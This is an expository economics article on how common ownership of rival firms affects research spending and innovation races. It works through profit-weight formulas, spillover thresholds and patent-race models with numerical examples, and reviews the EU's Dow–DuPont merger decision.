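# Effects of common ownership on corporate research and innovation races

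## What common ownership is and why it bears on research

Common ownership means that the same investors hold shares in two or more firms that compete or use related technology. Economists distinguish it from cross-ownership, in which one firm holds shares in another, such as a rival. Anyone who saves for retirement through an index fund, which buys shares in every company on a list, is a common owner in a small way. Common ownership begins to affect business decisions when the shareholdings are large enough that managers notice who their shareholders are and what else those shareholders own.

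Suppose an investment fund owns a tenth of each of two rival battery makers, A and B, and A's managers are considering a $100 million research project. If A's shareholders owned nothing else, the managers would only need to know whether the project would add more than $100 million to A's profits. But the fund also gains or loses from the project's effect on B. B's engineers may learn something from A's work and save money, which would make the project more attractive to the fund than to someone who owns only A. B may also lose customers to A's better battery, which would make the project less attractive to the fund. Common ownership could therefore raise or lower A's research spending, depending on which effect is larger, but it will do neither if A's managers ignore the fund's other holdings.

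The idea goes back to *Financial transaction costs and industrial performance* (Rotemberg, 1984), which proposed that managers act on a weighted average of their shareholders' interests, including their interests in other firms. *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (Salop and O'Brien, 2000) turned the proposal into a framework that antitrust economists could apply to partial shareholdings. Interest revived when a few asset managers became the largest shareholders in most large American companies. *The Common Ownership Hypothesis* (Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson, 2019) reports that at the start of 2018, BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street and Fidelity together managed over $16 trillion, and one of the four was the largest shareholder in 88% of S&P 500 firms.

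Technology investors, as well as index funds, can be common owners. For example, SoftBank's Vision Fund bought large stakes in competing ride-hailing companies, which drew the attention of several competition authorities.

Much of the ensuing debate has been about prices, especially air fares and bank fees. A common owner has a clear reason to dislike a price cut, which only takes customers from rivals. Research is a harder case because a discovery may also benefit rivals. Regulators have nonetheless extended the concern to research. *Common ownership, market power, and innovation* (Vives, 2019) reports that when the European Commission reviewed the merger of the chemical companies Dow and DuPont in 2017, it noted that large agrochemical firms had many shareholders in common and concluded that these firms should be expected to compete less intensely in innovation.

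### What one firm's research does to another

A technological spillover is a benefit that one firm's research gives to another firm without payment. Suppose a bakery spends a winter working out how to load its ovens so that they burn a third less fuel. One of its bakers then takes a job at a second bakery and brings the method along, so the second bakery's fuel bill falls too. Economists write β for the share of one firm's research effort that benefits another firm. At β = 0 the second bakery gains nothing from the first bakery's work, and at β = 1 it gains as much as if it had done the work itself.

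Business stealing is the part of an innovator's extra profit that it takes from rivals. If the first bakery develops a better croissant, people on the street eat about as many croissants as before but buy more of them from the first bakery. Most of its extra profit therefore comes from the bakery opposite. The strength of this effect depends on product similarity, written a, which measures how closely the two firms' products substitute for each other. If the second shop sold shoes instead, it would lose no profit to the better croissant.

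Business stealing is most severe in an innovation race, where the first firm to succeed takes most of the prize, as when two drug companies pursue the same patent. Models of these races describe a firm's speed by its hazard rate h, the chance per unit of time that it succeeds, given that no firm has yet succeeded. A firm that spends more raises its own hazard rate and so lowers the chance that its rival succeeds first.

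Two firms can be close in technology but far apart in products, or the reverse. Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2024), in *Innovation*, illustrate this with IBM, Intel, Motorola and Apple. One of their measures of closeness compares the technical fields in which two firms hold patents, and the other compares the industries in which they make their sales. On the patent measure, IBM scored 0.76 with Intel and 0.64 with Apple, compared with an average of 0.038 for pairs of firms in the sample. On the sales measure, IBM scored 0.65 with Apple but only 0.01 with Intel, a little below the average of 0.015. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street were among the largest owners of all four companies in 2015.

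For those three investors, a discovery at IBM that Intel could use was almost entirely a gain, because Intel had hardly any sales for IBM to take. The same discovery might help Apple's engineers but also hurt Apple's sales. Antón and colleagues predict that common ownership will increase research in pairs like IBM and Intel and reduce it in pairs where rivalry outweighs learning. A single figure for the effect of common ownership on innovation would average over both kinds of pair and describe neither well.

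### The profit weight

Economists express the influence of shared owners as a profit weight, κ: how much a firm counts one unit of another firm's profit against one unit of its own. (Some authors, Vives among them, write λ.) Firm A then maximizes

profit of A + κ × profit of B.

When κ = 0, the firm behaves as if it and B had separate owners. When κ = 1, it gives B's profit the same weight as its own, as it would after a full merger. A value in between affects incentives as a partial merger would, but requires no agreement or contact between the two firms.

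The weight κ comes from the shareholders' portfolios. An investor with stakes s_A and s_B in the two firms receives a share s_A of A's profit and s_B of B's. A's investors hold different portfolios, so its managers cannot please them all. In the theory, the managers therefore add up what all the investors receive, weighting each investor by their influence over A. In this sum, A's profit and B's profit each have a total weight, and κ is the weight on B's profit divided by the weight on A's.

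To get a number out of this, one has to say how much influence each investor has. The usual assumption is proportional control, which means that influence over A is proportional to the stake in A. It gives

κ = Σ (s_A × s_B) / Σ (s_A²),

where both sums run over all investors. In words: multiply each investor's stake in A by the same investor's stake in B, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the squared stakes in A.

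In the example of the two battery makers, a founder holds 20% of A and the fund holds 10%. The fund also holds 10% of B, and an investor with no stake in A holds another 20% of B. Small shareholders, each with a negligible stake, hold the rest of both firms. Only the fund has a non-negligible stake in both, so the top of the fraction is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The bottom is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. This gives κ = 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, so A's managers count a dollar of B's profit as twenty cents of their own. The fund alone would give B's profit a weight of 1, since it owns equal shares of both firms, and the founder would give it a weight of 0. The managers' weight of 0.2 is between the two but much closer to the founder's.

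Even a weight of this size can reverse a decision. Suppose the $100 million project would bring A only $95 million but save B $40 million through spillovers. With separate owners, A drops the project because it would lose $5 million. With κ = 0.2, A's managers add a fifth of B's savings, $8 million, and go ahead. Now suppose the project would bring A $110 million but cost B $60 million in lost business. With separate owners, A goes ahead for a $10 million gain. With κ = 0.2, its managers also count $12 million of B's losses, so they drop the project.

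The small shareholders hold 70% of each firm but barely affect the result, because the product of two tiny stakes is so small that even thousands of them add up to almost nothing. Backus and colleagues regard this as a mathematical convenience with some truth in it. They cite a count of shareholder meetings in the first half of 2017 in which institutions voted 91% of their shares and individual investors 29% of theirs. But it also allows modest institutional stakes to produce large weights, and in contrived cases absurd ones. If ten investors each hold 1% of one firm and 3% of a second, and all other shareholders are too small to count, the formula implies that the first firm gives the second firm's profit three times as much weight as its own. Backus and colleagues find it difficult to imagine what a market with such a firm would look like.

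Proportional control is the weakest assumption. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2020) point out in *Theory and Measurement of Common Ownership* that nearly any account of how a company is run fits the general framework. The controversy is therefore over who has influence, and they note that research on corporate governance offers little guidance about that. In the example of the battery makers, κ falls from 0.2 to zero if the founder of A decides everything, and rises to a third if the managers give the founder and the fund equal weight, even though shareholdings are the same in each case.

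The same approach applies to cross-ownership. When two firms each hold a nonvoting 10% stake in the other, Vives's version of the formula gives a weight of 0.1 on the other firm's profit. He also shows that, for stakes of a given size and equal numbers of firms and investors, managers give less weight to rivals' profits under nonvoting cross-ownership than under common ownership.

### How far private and social returns diverge

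Spillovers push a firm's return on research below the research's value to society, because others benefit without paying, while business stealing pushes it above that value, because part of the firm's gain is another firm's loss. If business stealing were the larger effect, firms would do too much research, a possibility that Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, liken to an arms race. In that case, common owners who cut research back might benefit the public.

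The standard estimate, however, is that research returns more to society than to the firm that does it. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*, studied listed American firms from the early 1980s to 2001. They separated the two effects with the measures of closeness that Antón and colleagues later borrowed. A firm should gain when companies near it in technology spend more on research, and suffer when companies near it in product markets do. Since firms in the same field may all raise their spending at once for some unrelated reason, they relied on changes in research spending caused by changes in federal and state tax breaks. They estimated the private return to an additional dollar of research at 20.7% and the social return at 55.0%. Lucking and colleagues extended most of the data to 2015, with 1,985 firms in place of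 705, and found a wider gap, with a private return of 14% and a social return of 58%.

*Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* (Okumura, October 2026) recalculates the gap and finds it larger still. It puts the social return at 6.24 times the private return, whereas the method of Bloom and colleagues, applied to the same model of the American economy, gives 2.62. Most of the difference comes from what each method counts as the private return. Bloom and colleagues credit the innovator with the output that its rivals lose, valued at its full selling price. But a firm that wins a $100 sale from a rival gains less than $100, because it still has to pay to make the product. Okumura counts only the change in the innovator's profit. Dropping only the credit for rivals' lost output raises the older ratio from 2.62 to 5.01.

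Okumura takes the size of spillovers from Bloom and colleagues, so his figure does not independently confirm that they are large. But his results show that nearly the whole case for wanting more research than firms choose to do depends on what other firms learn from it. When he sets spillovers to zero, the social return across American public firms is only 1.14 times the private return, and for firms that account for 80% of research spending, an extra dollar of research is worth less to society than it costs.

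Common owners collect some of those spillovers, but this does not by itself show that they are good for research. The returns are averages over an economy in which most pairs of firms barely compete, while the worry about common ownership is mainly about direct rivals, where business stealing is strongest. A common owner also collects only what reaches the firms in its portfolio, so κ leaves out lower prices for customers and lessons learned by firms the owner does not hold. Even with a profit weight of 1 between A and B, A would leave part of the social return out of its calculation.

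### Why the question now concerns AI developers

This theory is hard to apply to companies that develop large AI models, because both effects are plausibly strong among them. They build on one another's published methods and hire from the same pool of researchers, which suggests large spillovers, and they sell similar products to the same customers, which suggests substantial business stealing. Some of them also share large investors. The usual concern is that firms do too little research, but with AI developers there is also a concern about capability racing, in which they spend or release faster than they otherwise would to stay ahead of rivals, perhaps with less safety testing. An investor with stakes in several developers might prefer a slower contest, since one developer's gain would be partly offset by losses at the others. The same investor might instead favor pooling, in which firms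 share research results, computing power or staff, or divide projects between them, and this could make the technology advance faster. Restraint could also let a competitor in which the common owners hold no stake take the lead. No study has measured the effect of common ownership among AI developers, so any conclusion about them is an inference from economic models, other industries, and what is known about who owns the developers and who controls them.

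## Cost-cutting research: when shared owners raise it and when they lower it

It is hard to judge by intuition whether spillovers or business stealing will have the larger effect, because the two interact. A shared owner who discourages rivalry makes each firm smaller, and a smaller firm gains less from lowering its production costs. Economists usually study this with a model in which research lowers production costs. *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy* (López and Vives, 2017; final version 2019) applies such a model to common ownership among identical firms. Antón and colleagues extended the approach to a whole economy, in which pairs of firms can differ in how similar their products are, how much they learn from each other and how many owners they share.

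### What each firm decides

Each firm chooses how much to produce, q, and how much research to do, x. One unit of research lowers the firm's own cost of making each item by 1, and lowers every other firm's cost per item by β. If an item would cost c to make without any research, firm i's unit cost is

c_i = c − x_i − β × (research of all other firms).

Research gets more expensive the more of it a firm does. The bill for x units is (γ/2)x², so doing twice as much costs four times as much, and a high γ means that research is expensive for what it achieves. The price of firm i's product falls as the firm sells more, and also as other firms sell more of something similar:

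p_i = A − q_i − a × (output of all other firms).

Here A is the price at which nobody would buy, and a is product similarity, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. As before, managers maximize their own firm's profit plus κ times the other firms' profits.

The best output for the firm is the one at which selling one more item would leave that sum unchanged. Writing Σq_j for the total output of the other firms, this gives

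q_i = ½ [A − c_i − aΣq_j − κaΣq_j].

The terms before the last one describe standard competition, in which a firm produces more when its costs are low and less when its rivals produce a lot. The last term comes from common ownership. Each additional item firm i produces lowers the price of each rival's product by a, so a rival selling q_j items loses a × q_j, and firm i's managers count κ times that loss as their own.

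The same reasoning applied to research gives

x_i = (1/γ) [q_i + κβΣq_j].

A discovery that cuts a firm's unit cost by 1 saves the firm 1 on each of the q_i items it makes. It also saves each rival β on each item the rival makes, and the firm's managers weight that saving by κ.

κ multiplies product similarity in the output decision and spillovers in the research decision. Product similarity does not appear in the research formula, so business stealing lowers research only indirectly: managers who want to spare the firm's rivals produce less, and with fewer items to make, they gain less from cutting the cost of each one. If the products are unrelated, this effect disappears and a higher κ can only raise research; if there are no spillovers, a higher κ can only lower it.

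### How large spillovers must be

To find the point at which the two effects balance, suppose that there are n firms, all alike. The two formulas become

q × D = A − c + x × [1 + β(n−1)], where D = 2 + a(n−1)(1+κ),

γx = q × S, where S = 1 + κβ(n−1).

D measures how strongly competition and common ownership hold output down, and S measures how much the managers' credit for spillovers adds to the reward for research. Solving the two equations for x gives

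x = (A − c) / (γD/S − [1 + β(n−1)]).

The profit weight appears only in the ratio D/S, so a higher κ raises research exactly when it increases S by a larger percentage than D. Starting from separate ownership, it adds κβ(n−1) to S, which was 1, and κa(n−1) to D, which was 2 + a(n−1). Comparing the two percentages and cancelling κ(n−1) from both sides leaves the condition

β > a / (2 + a(n−1)).

When products are identical, this condition reduces to β > 1/(n+1), which is López and Vives's result for the same kind of demand. Because κ has dropped out, the amount of common ownership affects how much research changes, but not whether it rises or falls.

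The threshold falls as firms are added: with identical products it is one third for two firms and one eleventh for ten. Suppose β is 0.1 and κ rises from 0 to 0.5. With two firms, S rises by 5% and D by 17%, so research falls. With ten firms, S rises by 45% and D by 41%, so research goes up slightly. A discovery now helps nine other firms instead of one, and the credit for spillovers grows in proportion. The restraint on output grows more slowly in percentage terms, because in a crowded market the output of so many rivals already holds each firm's sales down. (The comparison keeps κ fixed. In practice a new entrant might have different owners, which would bring the average weight down.)

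A complete example with two firms also shows the effects on costs and prices. The firms' products are identical, and A = 200, c = 100 and γ = 5.

| Spillovers β | Profit weight κ | Research per firm | Output per firm | Unit cost | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 7.2 | 36.0 | 92.1 | 128.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 6.4 | 30.6 | 92.9 | 138.8 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 7.5 | 37.3 | 88.1 | 125.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 8.4 | 32.4 | 86.5 | 135.1 |

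With weak spillovers, common ownership lowers both research and output. With strong spillovers, it raises research by 13%, but output still falls. The extra research cuts the cost of each item by about 1.5, but the firms also compete less, so the price rises by almost 10, or almost 8%. Higher research spending is therefore not enough to show that common ownership has helped customers.

### When output rises too

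For customers to benefit, research has to cut costs by enough to outweigh the firms' reluctance to compete. In the same model, a higher κ raises output when

β × [1 + β(n−1)] > aγ.

Cheap research (a low γ), dissimilar products, strong spillovers and a large number of firms all make this easier to satisfy. López and Vives use the two conditions to divide markets into three regions:

- Below the research threshold, a higher κ lowers both research and output.
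- Above it, but with the output condition unmet, research rises and output falls.
- Where the output condition also holds, both rise.

There is no region in which common ownership raises output but lowers research. Common ownership by itself reduces output, so output can rise only if research cuts costs enough to outweigh that effect.

In the two-firm example, aγ is 5, but the left side of the output condition cannot exceed 2 even if β is 1, so no amount of learning between the firms would make common ownership good for their customers. The result would be different if the firms learned from each other but their products had little in common, as is roughly the case for IBM and Intel. With a = 0.1 and β = 0.6, raising κ from 0 to 0.5 would increase research from 11.2 to 15.0 and output from 56.2 to 57.7.

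### Customers, shareholders and the public

Consumer surplus is the amount by which a product's value to its buyers exceeds what they pay, and total surplus adds the firms' profits. In this model consumer surplus rises only if output rises, so common ownership hurts customers in the first two regions. Total surplus can still rise in the second region, because the firms' gain from cheaper production may exceed the customers' loss from higher prices.

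For identical products, López and Vives's welfare formula implies that a small increase in κ raises total surplus when

[1 + κ(n−1)] × (change in output) + (1−κ)β(n−1) × (change in research) > 0.

An additional unit of output benefits society because its buyer values it at more than it costs to make. Additional research benefits society because rivals learn from it, and managers ignore part of that benefit. The share they ignore, 1 − κ, shrinks as common ownership grows. A small amount of common ownership can therefore be worthwhile even where a large amount would not be.

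In the two-firm example with β = 0.6, raising κ from 0 to 0.5 increases the firms' combined profits from 2,506 to 2,799 but reduces consumer surplus from 2,785 to 2,103. Total surplus falls from 5,291 to 4,902, even though research increases. The results improve with more firms. The next table, which also assumes identical products and γ = 5, gives the value that β must exceed for common ownership to have each effect. The values for total surplus are for a small increase in κ from zero.

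| Number of firms | Research rises | Total surplus rises | Output and consumer surplus rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | never | never |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.59 | never |
| 6 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.69 |

López and Vives found the same pattern in simulations of this kind of market. In one, the profit weight that maximizes total surplus is zero until β reaches about 0.4, then rises smoothly. The weight that is best for consumers stays at zero until β reaches 0.91, then jumps to 1.

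These numbers would be more useful if anyone knew β for particular groups of rivals. López and Vives cite an average β of 0.4 to 0.5 from Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, with large differences between industries. Taken at face value, that average is high enough for common ownership to raise research in every row of the table and total surplus in the lower rows, but too low for it to benefit consumers in any row. However, β for two particular rivals could differ greatly from this economy-wide average.

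Common ownership is also a clumsy way of rewarding spillovers, because the same profit weight also restrains output. If the two firms applied the weight of 0.5 only when deciding on research, as they might in a research partnership, and competed as usual for customers, then with β = 0.6 research would rise from 7.5 to 10.1, more than under common ownership. Output would also rise, from 37.3 to 38.7. López and Vives contrast their findings with an earlier result by the economists Leahy and Neary, in which cooperation in research raises both research and output whenever there are any spillovers. If firms can keep such a partnership from affecting their prices, it provides most of the benefits of common ownership without restraining sales.

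López and Vives show that profit per firm increases with the profit weight in all three regions, including the one where both research and output fall. Investors therefore gain from holding more of an industry's firms whether or not anyone else benefits, and a rise in profits afterward is not evidence that research has improved.

### When rivals can see the research

So far, we have assumed that firms choose research and output at the same time. But a company might build a large laboratory or a more efficient factory before its rivals set their output, and those rivals might see it and adjust. Research would then commit the firm to producing more, because its costs are visibly lower, and its rivals may cut back to avoid flooding the market.

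In this two-stage version, a firm's research has two opposing effects on rivals' output. It lowers their output because they expect the firm to produce more, and raises it because what they learn from the research reduces their own costs. With identical products and the demand used above, the first effect is stronger when β is below (1+κ)/2. Firms then do more research to take sales from rivals than they would if rivals could not see it. When β is above that level, firms do less, because their research leads rivals to produce more.

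In the two-firm example with weak spillovers (β = 0.1), common ownership raises research in López and Vives's two-stage model, reversing the one-stage result. Putting the same numbers into the two-stage equations gives research of 9.3 under separate ownership and 10.2 when κ is 0.5, whereas in the one-stage version it fell from 7.2 to 6.4. A rival with shared owners gives up sales more readily to a firm with lower production costs because it counts part of that firm's profit, so each firm has more to gain from being the lower-cost producer. Customers in the example still don't benefit, because output falls from 36.7 to 31.8.

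The prediction that common ownership lowers research when spillovers are weak is therefore less secure than the prediction that it raises prices. López and Vives found that their conclusions about welfare mostly carry over to the two-stage version, with two changes. First, the best level of common ownership tends to be higher when spillovers are strong, because firms do too little research when they fear it will help their rivals, and a higher κ corrects some of that. Second, a higher κ is in some cases better for consumers than for society as a whole, because firms do so much research, and therefore produce so much, that the fall in their profits offsets part of the benefit to customers.

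In one of López and Vives's simulations, with six firms and β = 0.65, consumer surplus first falls as κ rises from 0, then recovers and ends above its starting level at κ = 1. Consumers do best when the firms act as one, but a modest amount of common ownership leaves them worse off than none. A regulator therefore cannot assume that a partial move towards full cooperation would benefit consumers just because full cooperation would.

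It is unclear how often research works as a commitment. Firms may keep their research budgets secret, and López and Vives say there is little evidence that such commitments influence rivals.

### Dow and DuPont

The European Commission used the business-stealing half of this theory in its 2017 review of the merger between Dow and DuPont. It found that 17 investors together owned about 21% of BASF, Bayer and Syngenta and between 29% and 36% of Dow, DuPont and Monsanto. Wolters Kluwer's *Common ownership* (2019) summarizes the Commission's reasoning that a firm that does more research gives up profit today and earns it back later by competing on price. This reduces its rivals' future profits, so the research is less attractive to common owners.

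In the model, this is the case where spillovers are too small to matter. Vives suggests that tight patent protection is one sign of such an industry, so the argument might apply to pesticides if patents keep rivals from learning from one another's research. But the argument as summarized does not address how much they learn, which could change the conclusion. For six identical firms selling identical products, the one-stage model implies that common ownership lowers research only if the spillover parameter β is below one seventh. The usual concern that common ownership raises prices can hold even when spillovers are much stronger.

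Lawyers objected mainly to how little evidence the Commission offered. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Commission went from prices to research in a single paragraph, cited no economic studies, and apparently found no internal documents showing that shareholders had influenced the companies in this way. Harrison (2018) pointed out in *Common Ownership*, a presentation to competition lawyers, that 17 investors with these combined holdings would each own only 1% or 2% of each company on average, and that their holdings differed between companies.

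Small stakes can still produce a large κ under proportional control, so stake size alone does not settle the matter. Settling it would require evidence of how much say such investors have, but the Commission relied mostly on general statements, such as Vanguard's insistence that investing passively does not make it passive about how companies are run.

It is hard to tell how much the argument affected the Commission's decisions. The Commission treated common ownership as an "element of context" that made the industry less competitive than market shares suggested, but it did not object to the shareholdings themselves. It also had other reasons to worry about innovation, and it approved the merger on condition that DuPont sell large parts of its pesticide business, including its global research organization (European Commission, 2017). The buyer, FMC, also had owners in common with its rivals.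 A year later, when Bayer bought Monsanto, the Commission again counted common ownership against the merger but allowed BASF to buy the businesses that Bayer had to sell, reasoning that the debate about common shareholders was "not yet entirely settled".

The Commission's research centre then surveyed listed companies active in the European Union between 2007 and 2016. It found that 67% had shareholders who owned at least 5% of both that company and another. A summary from the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2020) describes the findings as vague and notes that the centre did not call for regulation.

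### Where the assumptions matter

López and Vives assume that all firms have the same costs, owners and ability to learn. Real firms differ, which matters in the research formula because a rival that produces more saves more from a discovery. Suppose a small firm makes 10 items and a large one makes 100, with κ = 0.2 and β = 0.3. If the small firm lowers its unit cost by 1, it saves 10, and its managers add 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6 for the large firm's savings, so their incentive to do research rises by 60%. If the large firm does the same, it saves 100 and its managers add only 0.6, so their incentive rises by 0.6%.

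Differences in size also magnify business stealing. If the two products were identical, the small firm's managers would want to cut production by 10 (half of 0.2 × 100), which is its entire output. A common owner would therefore encourage research at a small firm whose ideas are useful to a large one, but only if the small firm does not compete for the large one's customers. Antón and colleagues allow ownership and closeness to differ between pairs of firms, but even they assume that any two firms learn equally from each other, which rules out a leader whose rivals copy it but have nothing to teach it.

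All the numbers above are for markets where each additional item sold lowers the price by the same amount. If the price instead falls steeply at first and more gently later, firms pass more of any cost saving on to their customers, so they have less to gain from research and the spillover threshold is higher. López and Vives simulated such a market and found that with fewer than five firms, it was never best to have any common ownership.

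The main results survive when firms set prices instead of quantities, but the effect of product similarity no longer runs in only one direction. In an illustration by Vives with eight firms and β = 0.9, the best profit weight κ is close to 1 when products are unrelated, falls as they become more similar, and rises again as they become nearly identical. He explains that competition between nearly identical products is so fierce that a higher κ does little to relax it, while the benefit from spillovers remains large. Antón and colleagues, who model firms that choose quantities, predict that greater similarity always makes common ownership less favorable to research. That prediction is plausible over much of the range, but it may fail for the closest rivals, who worry regulators most.

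Both models also take ownership as given, although investors choose which shares to buy. If higher profit weights raise profits everywhere, investors have a reason to buy shares in competing firms, at least if they can count on one another to do the same. Other investors may buy into an industry because they expect its research to succeed. In that case, common ownership and research would rise together even if neither affected the other. Vives lists the choice of ownership among the questions theory has yet to address.

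Finally, progress in these models is gradual. Each bit of research lowers production costs slightly, every firm keeps the benefit of its own work, and a firm that does slightly less than its rival ends up with slightly higher costs. Antón and colleagues note that the results would be much the same if research improved products instead of making them cheaper to produce, but they consider only how much research firms do, not which projects they choose. The payoffs are different when only the first firm to make a discovery is rewarded, since a firm that finishes a week late may then earn nothing from its spending.

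## Races to be first: what shared ownership does to speed

Unlike gradual cost-cutting, an innovation race can leave the loser's shareholders with no return on the research unless they also own part of the winner. An investor with equal stakes in both firms cares about how soon one of them wins and how much the two spend, but not about which one wins.

### Two models of a patent race

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modeled several identical firms pursuing one prize, such as a patent. Each firm's research gives it a hazard rate, and a firm with a rate of 0.5 per year has about a 4% chance of succeeding in the next month, however long it has been trying. Hazard rates add, so two firms with rates of 0.5 are together as fast as one firm with a rate of 1, and the first success takes a year on average. Each firm's chance of winning is its share of the total rate, which here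 is a half.

Loury assumed that a firm pays for its research up front. Each firm then spends less as rivals are added, because it is less likely to win, but the first success still comes sooner because more firms are trying. He also found that, for a given number of firms, each spends more than would be best for society, even if the prize equals the full value of the discovery. A firm that speeds up counts its higher chance of winning as a gain, although much of the increase comes from lowering its rivals' chances.

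Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed one of Loury's assumptions by having firms pay for research continuously until one of them succeeds. Each firm then spends more when it has more rivals, because fast rivals shorten the race and the firm expects to pay for its own speed over a shorter period. Loury's assumption suits a laboratory that a firm must build before it can start, while Lee and Wilde's suits salaries and rented equipment.

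Both models are hard to test. The economics blog IPdigIT points out that firms file patents for many reasons besides beating a rival, so it is difficult even to tell when a patent race is taking place.

### Adding common owners

Neither model includes common owners, but the profit weight κ is easy to add. The numbers below are a worked example based on Lee and Wilde's version and do not describe any real industry.

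Two firms compete for a prize of 100. A firm with hazard rate h pays 50h² a year until one of them succeeds, so doubling its speed costs four times as much. Both firms discount the future at a rate of 0.1, or about 10% a year. At the start of the race, firm i's value is

V_i = (100h_i − 50h_i²) / (0.1 + h_i + h_j).

The top of the fraction is the firm's expected gain per year while the race lasts, which is its yearly chance of winning times the value of the prize, minus its yearly research spending. Dividing by the bottom adds up these gains over time, allowing for the chance that the race ends and for money being worth less the later it arrives.

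The firm chooses h_i to maximize V_i + κV_j. The best choice satisfies

h_i = 1 − (V_i + κV_j)/100.

A success earns the winning firm 100 but ends the race, so neither firm can win later. A firm with separate owners subtracts from the 100 only the value of its own later chances, V_i. A firm with common owners also subtracts κ times the value of its rival's later chances, so it chooses a lower speed.

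When both firms choose in this way, the common hazard rate h solves

(3 − κ)h² − 2(1 − κ − r)h − 2r = 0,

where r is the discount rate. The table gives the results for r = 0.1 and for a much higher rate of 1, at which a prize a year away is worth only 37% as much as a prize today.

| Discount rate | Profit weight κ | Hazard rate per firm | Expected wait (years) | Combined value of the firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
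| 0.1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 60.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 1.03 | 68.7 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.27 | 1.85 | 73.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 36.7 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 37.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 38.2 |

At the lower discount rate, raising κ from 0 to 1 makes the expected wait more than two and a half times as long. Each firm's annual research spending falls from 24 to less than 4, and the firms' combined value rises by a fifth. At the higher discount rate, the expected wait grows by only about a third.

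Even with κ = 1, the two firms are faster than a single firm would be. With r = 0.1, a firm with no rival would choose a hazard rate of 0.36 and take 2.8 years on average, compared with 1.85 years for two firms under joint control. The two firms are faster because running two laboratories at moderate speed costs less than running one at high speed. The result also assumes that each firm's luck is independent of the other's. If both tried the same approach and it failed, the second laboratory would add little.

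### Beating the rival and arriving soon

The discount rate matters so much because a firm has two reasons to hurry. It wants to win the prize instead of its rival, and it wants the prize soon. Common ownership weakens only the desire to beat the rival.

Loury's version, in which firms pay up front, makes the distinction explicit. With the profit weight added, the benefit to firm i of a slightly higher hazard rate is proportional to

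r + (1 − κ)h_j.

The first term is the benefit of getting the prize sooner, and the second is the benefit of taking it from the rival. Suppose the rival's hazard rate is 0.7. If r is 0.1, the sum under separate ownership is 0.8, and setting κ to 1 removes the second term, which is seven-eighths of the sum. If r is 1, the sum is 1.7, and the same change removes only about two-fifths of it.

In the worked illustration, two separately owned firms that do not discount the future would still finish in nine months on average, only because each wants to be first. Under joint control, they would have no reason to hurry and would go as slowly as possible, because slower research is cheaper.

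The discount rate can represent interest and also the risk that the prize loses its value, for example because a different technology makes it obsolete. Given that risk, the owners lose from delay whichever of their firms wins. A third competitor in which they hold no stake would have a similar effect.

Whether a slower race is worse for the public depends on how much the discovery is worth to society. If the prize of 100 were its full value to society, κ = 1 would produce the best speed, because the owners would receive all the benefits and pay all the costs. But discoveries are often worth more to society than to their owners, which makes delay more harmful. In the illustration with r = 0.1, separate ownership is better for society than κ = 1 if the discovery's value to society is more than about 2.4 times the prize.

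### When both firms can succeed

A patent race has one winner, but in many markets two firms can both sell a new product, even if one develops it later. In *Overlapping Ownership and Product Innovation*, Stenbacka and Van Moer (2022) model two firms that each try to create a new product. A firm that spends x succeeds with probability f(x), and each additional dollar raises that probability by less than the one before. If only one firm succeeds, it earns a monopoly profit of π. If both succeed, each earns a fraction δ of π, and a firm that fails earns nothing. There are no research spillovers between the firms.

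Rewritten with the profit weight κ, their condition for the best level of spending is

f′(x_i) × π × [1 − f(x_j) + f(x_j) × R] = 1, where R = δ − κ(1 − δ).

Here f′(x_i) is the increase in firm i's chance of success from one more dollar. The expression in square brackets is the value of success to the firm, as a share of monopoly profit. Success is worth the whole monopoly profit if the rival fails, but only R if the rival succeeds too, because the firm then earns δ but also reduces the rival's profit from 1 to δ, and its managers count κ times that loss.

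Common ownership affects spending only through R, on which it has two opposing effects. The business-eroding effect lowers R, because managers give more weight to the rival's loss. The competition-softening effect raises R, because two firms with common owners compete less intensely if both succeed, which increases δ. When both firms invest, a higher κ lowers their spending if

(increase in δ per unit of κ) < (1 − δ)/(1 + κ).

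Which effect is larger depends on how the firms compete afterward. Stenbacka and Van Moer analyzed two standard cases. In Cournot competition, firms choose how much of an identical product to make. In Hotelling competition, firms set prices for products that differ, which economists picture as two shops at opposite ends of a street. Customers live all along the street, and each buys one item from the shop that is cheaper, including the cost of the trip. The next table gives R in both cases, for customers who value the item at 1 and pay 0.3 to travel the whole street.

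| Profit weight κ | R, Cournot | R, Hotelling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.21 |

With Cournot competition, investment always falls as κ rises. Even separately owned firms each earn 44% of monopoly profit, and they could earn at most 50% each by splitting it equally. Softer competition can therefore add little profit, so the business-eroding effect is always larger.

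With Hotelling competition, investment falls, then rises, then falls again as κ increases. Each shop charges 0.3/(1 − κ), so the price rises slowly at first and then steeply. The shops lose no sales by charging more, because everyone on the street still buys. Once κ passes about 0.35, the prospect of these higher prices makes success more attractive, and investment rises. At about 0.65, the price reaches 0.85, the most that a customer in the middle of the street will pay, and stops rising. Beyond that point only the business-eroding effect remains, so investment falls again.

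In the Hotelling case, investment at κ = 1, as in a merger, is the same as under separate ownership. At most levels in between, ownership does affect investment, so a regulator who knew only the two endpoints might wrongly conclude that it makes no difference to research.

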